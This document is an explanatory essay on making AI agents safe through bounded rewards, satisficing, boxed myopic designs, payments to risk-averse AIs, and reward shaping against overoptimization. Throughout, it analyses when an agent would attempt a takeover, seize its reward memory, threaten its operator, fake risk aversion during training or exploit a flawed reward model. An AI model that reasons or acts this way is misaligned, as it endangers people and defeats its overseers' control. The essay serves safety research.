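An agent that has finished its task may therefore be less cautious than one that still has work to do. Designers could try to give it something to lose, which is also the idea behind paying risk-averse AIs to cooperate. A recurring goal, such as making a million paperclips every year, also gives the agent something to lose. After thousands of recounts, a mistake in this year's total is much less likely than a conflict with people that ruins next year's production.

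The prospect of being switched off early, however, makes a takeover more attractive. If the agent expects a 20% chance that people will stop it before it makes its first paperclip, its expected reward for behaving well is only 0.8. A takeover that would remove this danger is then the better option if its chance of success is above about 80%.

### Agents that settle for good enough

One could instead tell the agent to stop once success is probable enough. An agent that looks for an acceptable option rather than the best one is called a satisficer. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer may be as dangerous as a maximizer.

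Armstrong's satisficer gets one unit of utility per paperclip and has a target of 9. It meets the target once it is 90% sure of having made ten paperclips, because its expected utility is then 9. A maximizer always makes the choice with the highest expected utility, whereas a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so using a maximizer usually gives an expected utility at least as high. If the agent can easily rewrite its own code, turning itself into a maximizer may be the simplest way to reach the target. It could also build a separate maximizer.

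A commenter gave the example of Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, who enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she turns them down. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, since they meet her target, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for 10 and so expect 9 overall. Sally can therefore reach her target of an expected 9 only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

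The example depends on Sally making one decision at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she could plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting herself. Armstrong took this as further support for his argument, because a satisficer that plans this way already acts like a maximizer in such cases. But when several strategies reach the target, the satisficer can still choose a modest one. Another commenter suggested that it might avoid a takeover because a takeover would provoke opposition.

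If ordinary behavior already meets the target, the agent has no reason to become a maximizer. It has no reason not to, either, because every option above the target is equally acceptable. Its safety then depends on how it breaks ties, which the definition of a satisficer leaves open. (A quantilizer fills this gap by choosing at random from a set of good options.)

Armstrong's satisficer has a target for the average number of paperclips, while an agent with bounded utility has a cap on the value of each outcome. A satisficer with a target of 9 would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is 10. An agent that counts at most 9 paperclips in any outcome considers the same gamble nearly worthless. In RLHF, applying a sigmoid to the average reward instead of to each answer's reward causes the satisficer's problem, since a rare, huge reward can still raise the average.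 With a cap of 9 on each outcome, Sally expects a utility of 8.5 whether she takes the 9 paperclips or holds out for 10, so she has no reason to rewrite herself. But an agent with bounded utility is already a maximizer, so Bostrom's argument about raising the probability of success applies to it directly.

### Securing the source of reward

A reinforcement learning agent has to learn from experience what produces its reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to take control of the process that produces its reward, with catastrophic results.

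Suppose an operator judges the agent's work and enters a reward between 0 and 1, which a computer stores in memory. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The reward might be the operator's judgment, or it might be whatever number the memory holds. An agent that plans far ahead has a reason to test this, for example by finding a way to change the stored number once. If the reward follows the memory, the agent gets the most reward by setting the number to 1 and keeping everyone else away from the computer. It can't earn more than 1 at any step, but it has to keep receiving 1s, and anyone who might correct the number or cut the power threatens all of its future reward.

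The argument makes six assumptions, each of which is compatible with a ceiling on the reward. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses, and it must be rational about what is worth learning. It must not start with a strong bias against the memory hypothesis, and it must be able to test the hypotheses without giving up much. Seizing control of the reward must be physically possible, and the agent must be able to defeat people who try to stop it.

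The assumption about bias could fail for a system that has only seen chess positions. For such a system, "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a memory cell in a computer that simulates chess. Cohen considers this failure less likely for agents that work in the real world and have to model it in detail.

Critics raise a more basic objection, that training an agent with rewards need not make reward its goal. A monk may understand that a narcotic would feel more rewarding than meditation and still refuse it, because taking it would change what he cares about. Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward. An agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat reward as evidence of success, find out what causes it, and then do that. This seems convincing for the games, but it is less clear that an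 agent would keep pursuing reward in a familiar job whose purpose it already understands.

### Why a longer horizon raises the stakes

Even if the reward for each step is capped, the total can grow with the number of steps. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 per step for honest work, out of a maximum of 1. A takeover would require 1,000 steps with no reward. If it succeeded, the agent would earn 1 at every later step, and if it failed, the agent would earn nothing more.

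| Steps left | Total from honest work | Total from a successful takeover | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 0 | never worth it |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | never worth it |
| 20,000 | 18,000 | 19,000 | 94.7% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 99,000 | 90.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 999,000 | 90.1% |

With 10,000 steps or fewer, the agent gains nothing from a takeover, even one that is certain to succeed. As the horizon lengthens, the chance of success needed to make a takeover worthwhile falls toward 90%, the share of the maximum reward that honest work already earns. The ceiling therefore still discourages risky takeovers over a long horizon, especially if honest work earns a large share of the maximum reward.

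Discounting can shorten the agent's horizon without setting a fixed end. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, a delay of 1,000 steps makes later rewards nearly worthless, so the takeover is never worth trying. With a discount of only 0.001% per step, a takeover with a 91% chance of success is worth trying.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studies how discounting affects power-seeking. It measures power by how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible reward functions, and its results cover bounded ones. When the agent cares only about the next step, the most power-seeking actions in simple environments lead to states with the most immediate options. When the agent doesn't discount the future at all, staying put is as power-seeking as anything else, because no action can be expected to increase its power. An agent with a bounded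 reward can still have reason to keep options open, and how much it discounts the future affects which ones.

A deadline can also stop the endless checking. If the goal is to have a paperclip on the desk at noon, an inspection after noon has no value because the agent can no longer fix anything. But if the goal is to deliver a paperclip as soon as possible, the agent might deliver one and then spend centuries checking, in case it has to deliver another. A fixed deadline works only if the agent cannot move it. If the computer's clock defines noon, the agent can gain more time by stopping the clock.

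### Boxed Myopic AI

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed Boxed Myopic AI, an agent with both a bounded reward and a closed episode. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. It chooses actions only to maximize the total reward for the current episode, which has a fixed number of steps. If the operator goes to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0.

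The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. By then, the agent has received all its reward, so conquering the world would come too late to increase it. The safety argument depends on this timing, not on the ceiling on the reward. It would work just as well with rewards of up to a million, as long as the door stayed closed until the last one arrived.

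To learn, the agent sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more, and the probability falls to zero over time. Cohen and colleagues proved that the agent eventually collects reward at least as well as the mentor would.

The memory hypothesis is a problem here too, because the agent might suspect that its reward is whatever the computer has stored, and that it could still raise this reward by tricking the operator into having someone alter the memory later. The design therefore gives less weight to models of the world that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that tracks only the room should need less memory than one that also tracks the outside consequences of the agent's actions, so with a severe enough penalty, the agent should eventually discard models in which outside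 power is useful.

The proof assumes that the agent's candidate models include the true environment, and that its candidate policies for the mentor include the true one. It also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside power is useful needs more memory than the true model. The evidence for this is indirect. Among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. Finally, the proof assumes that no information leaves the room and that nobody tampers with the computer.

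Even then, the guarantee applies only in the long run. The probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as the memory penalty becomes more severe. For earlier episodes, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would quickly learn that opening the door brings no more reward. Nobody can run the algorithm as written, because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives.

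The box doesn't ensure that the agent's answers are correct, because the agent earns reward for convincing the operator, who may not notice a mistake. The agent might also threaten to cause harm outside the box unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues consider such threats weak, because the operator could defeat them by doing nothing after leaving the room.

### Agents unsure how close they are to the ceiling

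The calculations so far assume that an agent knows how much it has left to gain. Suppose an agent's utility rises evenly from 0 with no paperclips to 1 with a million. The agent is 99% sure that a warehouse already holds a million, but there is a 1% chance that the warehouse is empty. More paperclips add nothing if the warehouse is full, so the agent's only reason to make them is the chance that it is empty. Beckstead and Thomas's utopia with doubtful historical records has the same structure.

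Making another half a million paperclips would raise expected utility by 0.005. If the work itself lowers utility by 0.001, the agent still does it, and would stop only if it were at least 99.8% sure that the warehouse was full. If the work doesn't lower utility at all, almost any doubt that the warehouse is full is enough to keep the agent making paperclips.

Doubt doesn't make every drastic plan attractive, however. A takeover might have a 90% chance of providing a million new paperclips and a 10% chance of destroying the warehouse and leaving none. The chance of gaining paperclips if the warehouse is empty adds 0.009 to expected utility, while the chance of destroying a full warehouse subtracts 0.099. The agent therefore keeps producing paperclips but avoids the takeover, as long as failure would endanger the paperclips it probably already has.

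An agent might also be unsure where its ceiling is, perhaps because it is still learning what its designers want. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that they want one paperclip and a 10% chance that they want a trillion. If each paperclip is worth one unit up to the ceiling, making a trillion has an expected value of about 100 billion units, compared with one unit for stopping at the first. The agent would therefore act almost entirely on the less likely hypothesis and keep making paperclips, even though it thinks one is probably enough.

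An average of bounded utility functions can be unbounded. Suppose an agent is uncertain about its goal, and the ceiling on its utility is 2 paperclips with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, like the payoffs in the St. Petersburg game. Each possible utility function has a maximum, but the agent's expected utility rises by one unit every time it doubles its number of paperclips.

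Rescaling each possible utility function to have a maximum of 1 restores the bound. In the example with one paperclip or a trillion, stopping at one is then worth 0.9 and making a trillion is worth 1. If a successful takeover would yield the trillion and a failed one would leave nothing, the agent would need a better than 90% chance of success to attempt it. Without the rescaling, it would accept a chance of about one in 100 billion.

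## Diminishing returns to resources and agents that prefer a safe small payment

An agent with a ceiling on its utility has little reason to risk a takeover if honest work already brings it most of what it could get. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill base a safety proposal on this idea in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They argue that companies should train AIs to value additional money, computing power and other resources less the more they already have, and then pay them for their work. A misaligned AI, one with goals its developers never intended, would then prefer a modest wage to a risky rebellion.

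Suppose a misaligned AI wants paperclips and thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing the universe. If every unit of resources is worth the same to it, only an offer of more than half the universe would stop it from trying. Few people would want to give up that much, and the AI would have little reason to believe the promise. If additional resources quickly become less valuable to the AI, an offer of a few hundred dollars may be enough to dissuade it.

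This ceiling applies to the AI's utility over resources, which is separate from its training reward. A company could keep every reward between 0 and 1 and still end up with an AI that wants the billionth dollar as much as the first. Thornley and MacAskill also advise against paying in points that the company controls, because an AI could learn to be cautious about points and still value each extra paperclip as much as the last. Real resources, by contrast, can buy nearly anything an AI might want. If a rational, well-informed AI is cautious about dollars and can turn them into paperclips at a fixed rate, it will be cautious about paperclips too.

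### Earlier versions of the idea

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, observed that an AI with doubtful chances of winning a conflict has less motive to start one. He suggested building AIs that people could satisfy with a small amount of resources. Bostrom took up the idea in *Superintelligence*.

In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon gave the example of an AI that values copies of a certain genome, up to a maximum of n. If n is small, the AI prefers a trillionth of the universe for certain to a 10% chance of all of it. If n copies would fill the universe, it prefers the gamble. If n is far larger than that, the AI may stake everything on the slim chance that unknown physics gives access to vastly more resources. It might then be fairly cautious again about gambling for the whole universe,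 because owning all of it would not make the AI proportionally better at physics experiments.

Shulman argued in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* that most utility functions lead to risk aversion over resources, with a narrow class of exceptions. Thornley and MacAskill don't rely on this argument, since they want companies to train AIs to be risk-averse.

### The CARA function and the $394 offer

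The target they recommend is constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth, including the present value of its future payments, and α sets how risk-averse the AI is. With α at 0.01 per dollar, $100 has a utility of 0.63, $400 has a utility of 0.98, and no amount reaches 1.

Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning unlimited resources and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. Its expected utility is 0.5. The company offers x dollars for cooperation, but the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that the company will pay. Cooperation is better if

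0.51 · (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This requires e^(−0.01x) to be below 1/51, so x must be above 100 · log 51, or about $393.18. An offer of $394 is enough, even against the whole universe. In general, if p is the chance of payment and s is the chance that a rebellion succeeds, the offer must exceed

(1/α) · log[ p / (p − s) ]

The table shows how the price depends on trust when a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and α is 0.01.

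| AI's confidence that the company will pay | Offer needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | $70 |
| 75% | $110 |
| 60% | $179 |
| 51% | $393 |
| 50.01% | $852 |
| 50% or less | no offer is enough |

If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying tens or even thousands of times more, in case the company has misjudged the AI. They would also pay each running copy separately, because copies may not care about one another's income.

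Payments could also buy honest effort. Suppose a piece of safety research would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. An AI that valued all resources equally would want almost 2% of the universe for doing it well, while the CARA agent would want $1.99.

Diminishing returns alone would not make these deals cheap. Suppose the universe is worth 10³⁰ dollars and an AI's utility is log(1 + w), which has no ceiling. For the AI to prefer a 51% chance of payment to a 50% chance of getting the universe, the company would have to offer about a quarter of the universe. Even if the AI were 99% sure of payment, the price would be more than a quadrillion dollars.

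### How risk-averse to make an AI

The offer needed to keep an AI from rebelling is inversely proportional to α, so a more risk-averse AI can be offered less. But it is also more willing to misbehave for a small, nearly certain gain. In the last column of the table, the AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success.

| α | Value of a coin toss for $100 | Offer that beats a 50% chance of the universe | Steals the $10? |
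|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | $50.00 | $3.93 million | No |
| 0.001 | $48.75 | $3,932 | No |
| 0.01 | $37.99 | $393 | No |
| 0.1 | $6.93 | $39 | Yes |
| 1 | $0.69 | $3.93 | Yes |

The AI switches to theft once α exceeds about 0.07. A larger offer wouldn't prevent this, because $394 is already so close to the ceiling. Only more trust that it will be paid would, and at an α of 0.1, the AI would have to be at least 63% sure of payment to choose the offer over theft.

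At the other extreme, an AI with an α of 0.000001 needs about $1,000 a day, which Thornley and MacAskill think a company could afford for superintelligent labor. They see this wide range of workable values as an advantage, since training is imprecise. However, a low α is hard to teach using small gambles, because an AI with this α values a coin toss for $100 at almost exactly $50, as an AI with no risk aversion would.

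### Why existing wealth makes no difference

If an AI already has wealth w and takes a gamble X, its expected utility is

1 − e^(−αw) · E[e^(−αX)]

The AI's wealth multiplies the second term by the same factor for every gamble, so it never changes which gamble is best. The same is true of any independent gains or losses it expects from elsewhere.

An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth refuses a coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100 if it has less than $300, and accepts if it has more. A CARA agent with an α of 0.01 refuses the same toss no matter how rich it is.

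Paying an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) doesn't make it more willing to take risks. Trainers can also tell whether it chose correctly without knowing how much it owns, what it expects to earn, or whether it counts other copies' money as its own. Only CARA and risk-neutral agents have this property.

### Two ways to train with real payments

In Resource Lottery Training, the company offers the AI a choice such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. It trains the AI to choose the option with the higher CARA utility, runs the chosen lottery, and lets the AI spend its winnings, subject to safety checks. With α at 0.01, the gamble is worth as much as a certain $4.88, so the AI should choose it. The trainer has to know what probabilities the AI assigns, so an AI trained this way might still be reckless when the odds are unclear, even if it is cautious when they are known,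 as in roulette.

Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning avoids this problem by attaching payments to ordinary training. The reward stays the same, and the AI sees how much each reward pays. For a task with one final reward r and an AI that starts with nothing, the payment is

P = (1/α) · log[ 1 / (1 − k·r) ]

where k is a constant that sets the scale. Putting this payment into the CARA function gives a utility of exactly k·r. A policy with a higher average reward therefore always has a higher average CARA utility.

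For example, if α is 0.01 and k is 0.9, a reward of 0.55 pays $68 and a reward of 1 pays $230. Suppose one way of doing a task earns a reward of 0.55 every time, while another earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second pays more on average ($115 against $68), but its average reward is lower (0.5 against 0.55), so training teaches the AI to choose the first.

The formula stops working if k·r reaches 1, so this method needs a ceiling on the reward. It also needs more than two possible reward totals, because on a pass/fail test every AI that wants money tries to maximize its chance of passing, whatever its attitude to risk. For such tests, Thornley and MacAskill suggest letting the AI bet on its own success, or using the length penalties that many training systems already include.

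Neither method corrects errors in the proxy reward, so an exploit that earns a reward of 1 also earns the $230. Thornley and MacAskill reply that an agent can in principle cheat on tasks and still be risk-averse, but they want experiments to check whether training that rewards cheating weakens risk aversion.

### Experiments on larger stakes

A company can train an AI on small gambles, but it needs the AI to be cautious even when the prize is control of the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to high ones, mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small open language model. They trained it on hypothetical gambles with prizes of up to $100, checked progress with prizes of up to $1 million, and then tested it at up to $10 million and at astronomical stakes. The full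 range spanned 98 orders of magnitude. Because models tend to object that such sums make no sense, the astronomical questions explained that 10⁷⁰ dollars, for instance, stood for 10⁶⁰ times whatever $10 billion can buy today.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of the medium-stakes questions. In this hypothetical, the model has $70,000 in the bank. The cooperative option has an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything. The rebellious option has a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. The rebellious option is worth far more on average, but a CARA agent with an α of 0.01 chooses the cooperative one.

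The table gives the share of cooperative choices at astronomical stakes after each kind of low-stakes training.

| Method | How it works | Cooperative choices |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates 1,000 worked answers | 70% |
| Tie training | As above, but 300 questions have options exactly tied for best | 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | The model learns from 600 pairs that favor the CARA answer over the one with the highest average prize | 52% |
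| Activation steering | Researchers add a fixed vector to the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in a smaller and a larger Qwen model and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. Training did not significantly lower scores on a test of general knowledge. They also trained a reward model to recognize CARA reasoning, and it ranked such reasoning above answers that were too bold or too timid in 99.6% of pairs. This suggests that a reward model could supply the training signal, although judging an answer is easier than producing one.

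The rise from 2% to 70% is large, given how far the test was from the training data. But even the best models chose the rebellious option about a third of the time, and the researchers concluded that the models' caution was not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. The caution also partly carried over to decisions about lives saved and a user's money, which is only partly desirable, because the proposal calls for caution only about the AI's own resources.

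A model could also get many of these questions right without anything like a utility function. At such high stakes, the CARA agent cares almost entirely about the chance of the worst outcome, so the rule "pick the option less likely to lose everything" gives the same answer as the formula. In some tests, Dhoot and colleagues therefore hid the decision inside a larger task, replaced numbers with words such as "likely", or had the model act through a software tool.

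They also wrote a description of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained models to behave as if that description were always in view. This training used open-ended situations instead of menus of numerical gambles. On the altered tests, the best versions of two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained with Zhang and colleagues' methods. On two Gemma models, those methods did as well or better.

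When they weren't given a menu of options, models trained with the older methods often put their whole budget into the gamble. The largest Gemma model trained on the character description was too cautious on every question designed to test its exact degree of risk aversion. The character training also unintentionally increased all four models' preference for immediate rewards.

### Agents that expect to win

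If an AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than the company is to pay, no offer will dissuade it. An AI that was certain of receiving $800 would need to be more than 99.97% sure of victory to rebel, but it can never be certain that a promise will be kept. Like the one-paperclip agent, an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) will accept even a tiny gain if it has nothing to lose. Salamon pointed out that deals are useful only for AIs of intermediate power, because weaker ones are no threat and stronger ones are more likely to escape than people are to keep their word.

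Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit. They reply that weaker AIs will probably come first, including earlier versions of the same AI during training, which would have reason to suspect that any chance to take over was a test. Companies could pay those AIs to reveal their goals and to help align their successors. The proposal therefore gives time for this work, and its value depends on whether the work succeeds.

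Some critics worry that making AIs risk-averse would remove an early warning. An AI that didn't mind risk might attempt a takeover with poor odds and fail, alerting everyone to the danger. A cautious one might take small payments, or do nothing at all, until its chances improved. Defenders reply that waiting for a failed takeover means accepting the risk of a successful one. They would rather give the AI $1,000, instruct it to donate the money to a particular charity, and see whether it obeys. The critics answer that a misspent $1,000 would alarm far fewer people than a failed takeover. They are probably right, but that is a weak reason to want AIs that are willing to attempt a takeover.

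### Faking it in training

A misaligned AI that already understands its training could pretend to be risk-averse until the company deployed it. Thornley and MacAskill concede that their training could fail against such an AI if it also placed a high value on enormous quantities of resources. They hope to instill risk aversion before an AI can deceive them this way. In an experiment by other researchers, 32 training examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk-averse.

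They add that risk aversion is a broad target. Training an AI to follow instructions fails if it learns to want paperclips instead, but an AI that wants paperclips is tolerable if it is suitably risk-averse about resources. This is an advantage over training for more exact goals. However, a trait that 32 examples can create might also be easy for later training to undo.

### Outsiders with better offers

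If $394 can buy an AI's loyalty, a criminal or another misaligned AI might try to buy it too, but offering more wouldn't necessarily work. If the AI is 51% sure that its developer will pay and at most 50% sure that the outsider will, it prefers the developer's $394 to the outsider's offer of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill expect developers to be more credible, since they can build a long record of payments and plant fake offers that make the AI suspicious of outsiders.

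This defense depends on trust. An outsider who pays $70 in advance gives the AI a utility of 0.503, slightly more than a 51% chance of $394 does. So developers would have to make their own payments close to certain or prevent outsiders from paying in advance.

### Fear of catastrophe

The CARA function is bounded above but not below. With α at 0.01, a debt of $500 has a utility of −147, and utility falls exponentially as losses grow. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones, where each dollar can buy one more blue paperclip or prevent one red one. This AI would give up an almost certain supply of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

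Such an AI can prefer cooperating to taking over the world, even when a takeover could prevent a disaster. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a disaster that creates 2,000 red paperclips, and a successful rebellion would prevent it. Rebelling works half the time, so it lowers the risk to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the risk stays at 20%, but in 51% of those cases it has $394 to spend on blue paperclips, which makes the disaster about 98% less bad on the CARA scale. The chance of a disaster without payment is 9.8%, so the AI narrowly prefers to cooperate.

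The same reasoning keeps the AI obedient when its instructions raise the risk of disaster, up to a limit that depends on how sure it is that it could still collect and spend its wages during the disaster. If it is 90% sure, it will follow instructions that make the disaster up to ten times as likely. It would have to be 99.9% sure to follow instructions that make the disaster a thousand times as likely.

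Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that this leaves a problem. A risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. They advise against combining CARA with such a goal and prefer AIs that follow instructions within firm limits. For those AIs, causing a catastrophe would be serious disobedience. That helps only if the AI learns the intended goal, but the payments are meant for cases where it doesn't.

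### Reasoning a way out of risk aversion

Preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe is an extreme form of what Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. A sophisticated AI might decide this preference was foolish and change it. Thornley and MacAskill reply that it would have no obvious reason to, because CARA preferences are consistent and don't lead an agent into the usual series of trades that would leave it certainly worse off.

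Repeating the bet wouldn't change the AI's decision either. Many cautious people would refuse one favorable bet but accept a thousand of them, because the wins and losses would largely cancel out. A CARA agent refuses a bet when the average of e^(−αX) is above 1. For a series of independent bets, this average is the product of the individual averages, which is above 1 if each of them is. So an agent that refuses each bet alone also refuses the whole series. The same is true of many copies of the AI deciding together.

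This shows that the preferences are consistent, at least for ordinary gambles. But without a floor, a St. Petersburg game that pays in losses would be worse than every one of its own outcomes, so CARA agents can still face a version of Lin's problem. Consistency also doesn't guarantee that an AI will keep a preference. An AI that learned caution from gambles and ambition from other tasks could resolve the conflict in favor of ambition, even if its preferences about money had always been consistent.

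### Tests of whether the trait lasts

Cooperation rates would have to be far higher than those in the experiments so far. If an AI rebels a third of the time and its opportunities are independent, the chance of at least one rebellion is above half after two opportunities. Even if it rebels only 1% of the time, that chance reaches 63% after a hundred opportunities. A convincing result would involve thousands of trials with almost no failures, and a failure rate that didn't rise with the stakes.

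The trials should also use real money, because a model's answer about an imaginary bank account may not predict what it does with a real one. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. Researchers could then give the model ordinary training on difficult tasks, including some where cheating pays, and repeat the tests. A return toward the original 2% would show that the trait doesn't survive ordinary training.

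Testing whether a model is faking risk aversion requires a different experiment. Researchers could give a model a secret goal that it values without diminishing returns, along with a reason to hide it. They would then train the model to be risk-averse and convince it that nobody was watching. If it gave up a certain payment for a small chance of achieving its secret goal, the training would have taught it only to hide its ambition. If it took the payment, and kept doing so as the apparent prize grew, that would be much better evidence of real risk aversion than any current result. It would still not be proof, because nobody can safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world.

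## Whether overoptimization comes from the size of scores or their order

A bound on the training reward changes only the scores, unlike payments to a risk-averse AI, which work through what the AI wants. How much the bound helps therefore depends on what is wrong with the scores. One explanation of overoptimization is their size. A few flawed answers get enormous scores, and the chance of producing one outweighs everything else. If this is right, a ceiling should remove most of the harm. The other explanation is their order, meaning that the reward model ranks some bad answers above good ones. Squashing the scores never changes their ranking, so in this case a ceiling can only slow the policy's drift toward the bad answers.

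*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes an AI judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus noise. Without noise, a flattering answer outranks an honest one whenever the bias in its favor exceeds the honest answer's lead in true reward. If that lead is 0.1, a bias of 0.2 and a bias of 200 both put the flattering answer first, but only the bias of 200 also makes its score far too large.

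Either the size of the scores or their order could explain many reported failures. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The chatbot kept exploiting this until training collapsed. The apologies ranked too high, but they may also have scored far above all other responses.

### Preference as Reward

The best evidence for the size explanation comes from Fu and colleagues, who call their sigmoid reward Preference as Reward (PAR). In the current version of the paper, first posted in 2025, the reward for an answer with score r is

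(1/M) · Σ σ(r − r_ref)

where the sum runs over M reference answers that the starting model wrote to the same prompt. They used ten references by default, but one worked about as well. Leaving out the subtraction made the results much worse.

Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. The chatbot starts out as the same model that writes the reference answers, so the score differences begin near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Learning is fast there and slows as the scores climb into the region the researchers trust least. They found that the reward model's predicted preferences tracked an outside judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points over the reference, and became less reliable above that. Under the sigmoid, extending the lead beyond 1.4 points adds at most another 0.2 to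 the reward.

Fu and colleagues also argue that a bound helps the training algorithm. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward is still to come, and reinforces actions that turn out better than predicted. Large, erratic rewards make the critic harder to train, and a poor critic leads to erratic updates. They prove that if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the discounted return is at most 1/(1 − γ)².

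This theorem only weakly supports the sigmoid in particular. With the paper's γ of 0.999, it allows a variance of up to a million, and it holds for any reward within the same bounds, including raw scores divided by a large constant. The training curves are more persuasive, since the critic's errors were smaller and steadier with PAR than with unshaped scores.

### The comparison on Gemma2-2B

For the main comparison, Fu and colleagues used the small open model Gemma2-2B and about 33,000 training examples. Their reward model picked the preferred answer in roughly 70% of test comparisons. They trained a chatbot with each method for one pass through the data, with the KL penalty weight β set to 0.005. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared each chatbot's answers with the starting model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The win rates below are corrected for answer length.

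| Method | What it does | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | Uses the raw score | 0.1% |
| Clipping | Limits the score to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Standardizing | Subtracts the running mean and divides by the running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid | Takes the logarithm of a centered sigmoid | 47.6% |
| WARM | Averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% |
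| Min-max scaling | Maps the running minimum to 0 and the running maximum to 1 | 67.0% |
| PAR | Applies a sigmoid to the centered score | 70.8% |

Two methods that changed how the reward model was trained also ended at 0%. An unchanged chatbot would score 50%, so several of these methods made the chatbot much worse.

The unshaped, log-sigmoid, min-max and PAR rewards all come from the same reward model and rank the answers to any prompt the same way, but the win rates range from 0.1% to 70.8%. A wrong order can't explain that difference on its own, which supports the explanation based on the size of scores.

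Diminishing returns did not necessarily make the difference, because min-max scaling has none. At any moment, it only rescales the scores. If they span 20 points, min-max scaling with β at 0.005 has the same ideal policy as raw scores with β at 0.1. Fu and colleagues found separately that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 on raw scores lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Lowering a fixed ceiling on the score had a similar effect. Min-max scaling may therefore have worked mostly by reducing optimization pressure.

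The same could be true of PAR. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so at a given β, an extra point of raw score counts for at most a quarter as much as in unshaped training. Because every method used the same β, the comparison can't separate the effect of the reward's shape from the effect of how strongly each chatbot was optimized.

A second pass through the data is better evidence for the sigmoid's shape. The win rates of min-max scaling and WARM declined, while PAR's stayed high. Diminishing returns should have this effect, because each further point of score adds less reward than the last. But PAR's chatbot was probably still far from its ideal policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.005, the exponential tilt can multiply an answer's probability by as much as e^200, a limit too high to give any protection. The second pass shows that PAR's chatbot approaches the highest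 scores slowly, but doesn't show what it would do once it reached them.

### Why clipping failed

Clipping, apparently the simplest way to bound a reward, did no better than leaving the scores alone, and the chatbot trained with it gave answers more than three times as long as the starting model's. This is probably because the clipping limits move with the chatbot's average score, so the reward is bounded at any given moment but has no fixed ceiling over the whole run. Suppose the chatbot's scores average 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and clipping limits rewards to between 1 and 3. A good answer with a score of 3 and an exploit with a score of 10 both earn 3. Once the chatbot has learned to score about 3 on average, the limits become 2 and 4, so the good answer still earns 3 but the exploit earns 4.

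Standardizing has a related weakness, since it can magnify small differences in score, as it does in GRPO. Under min-max scaling, the running minimum and maximum can only move apart, so the same difference in score never counts for more over time.

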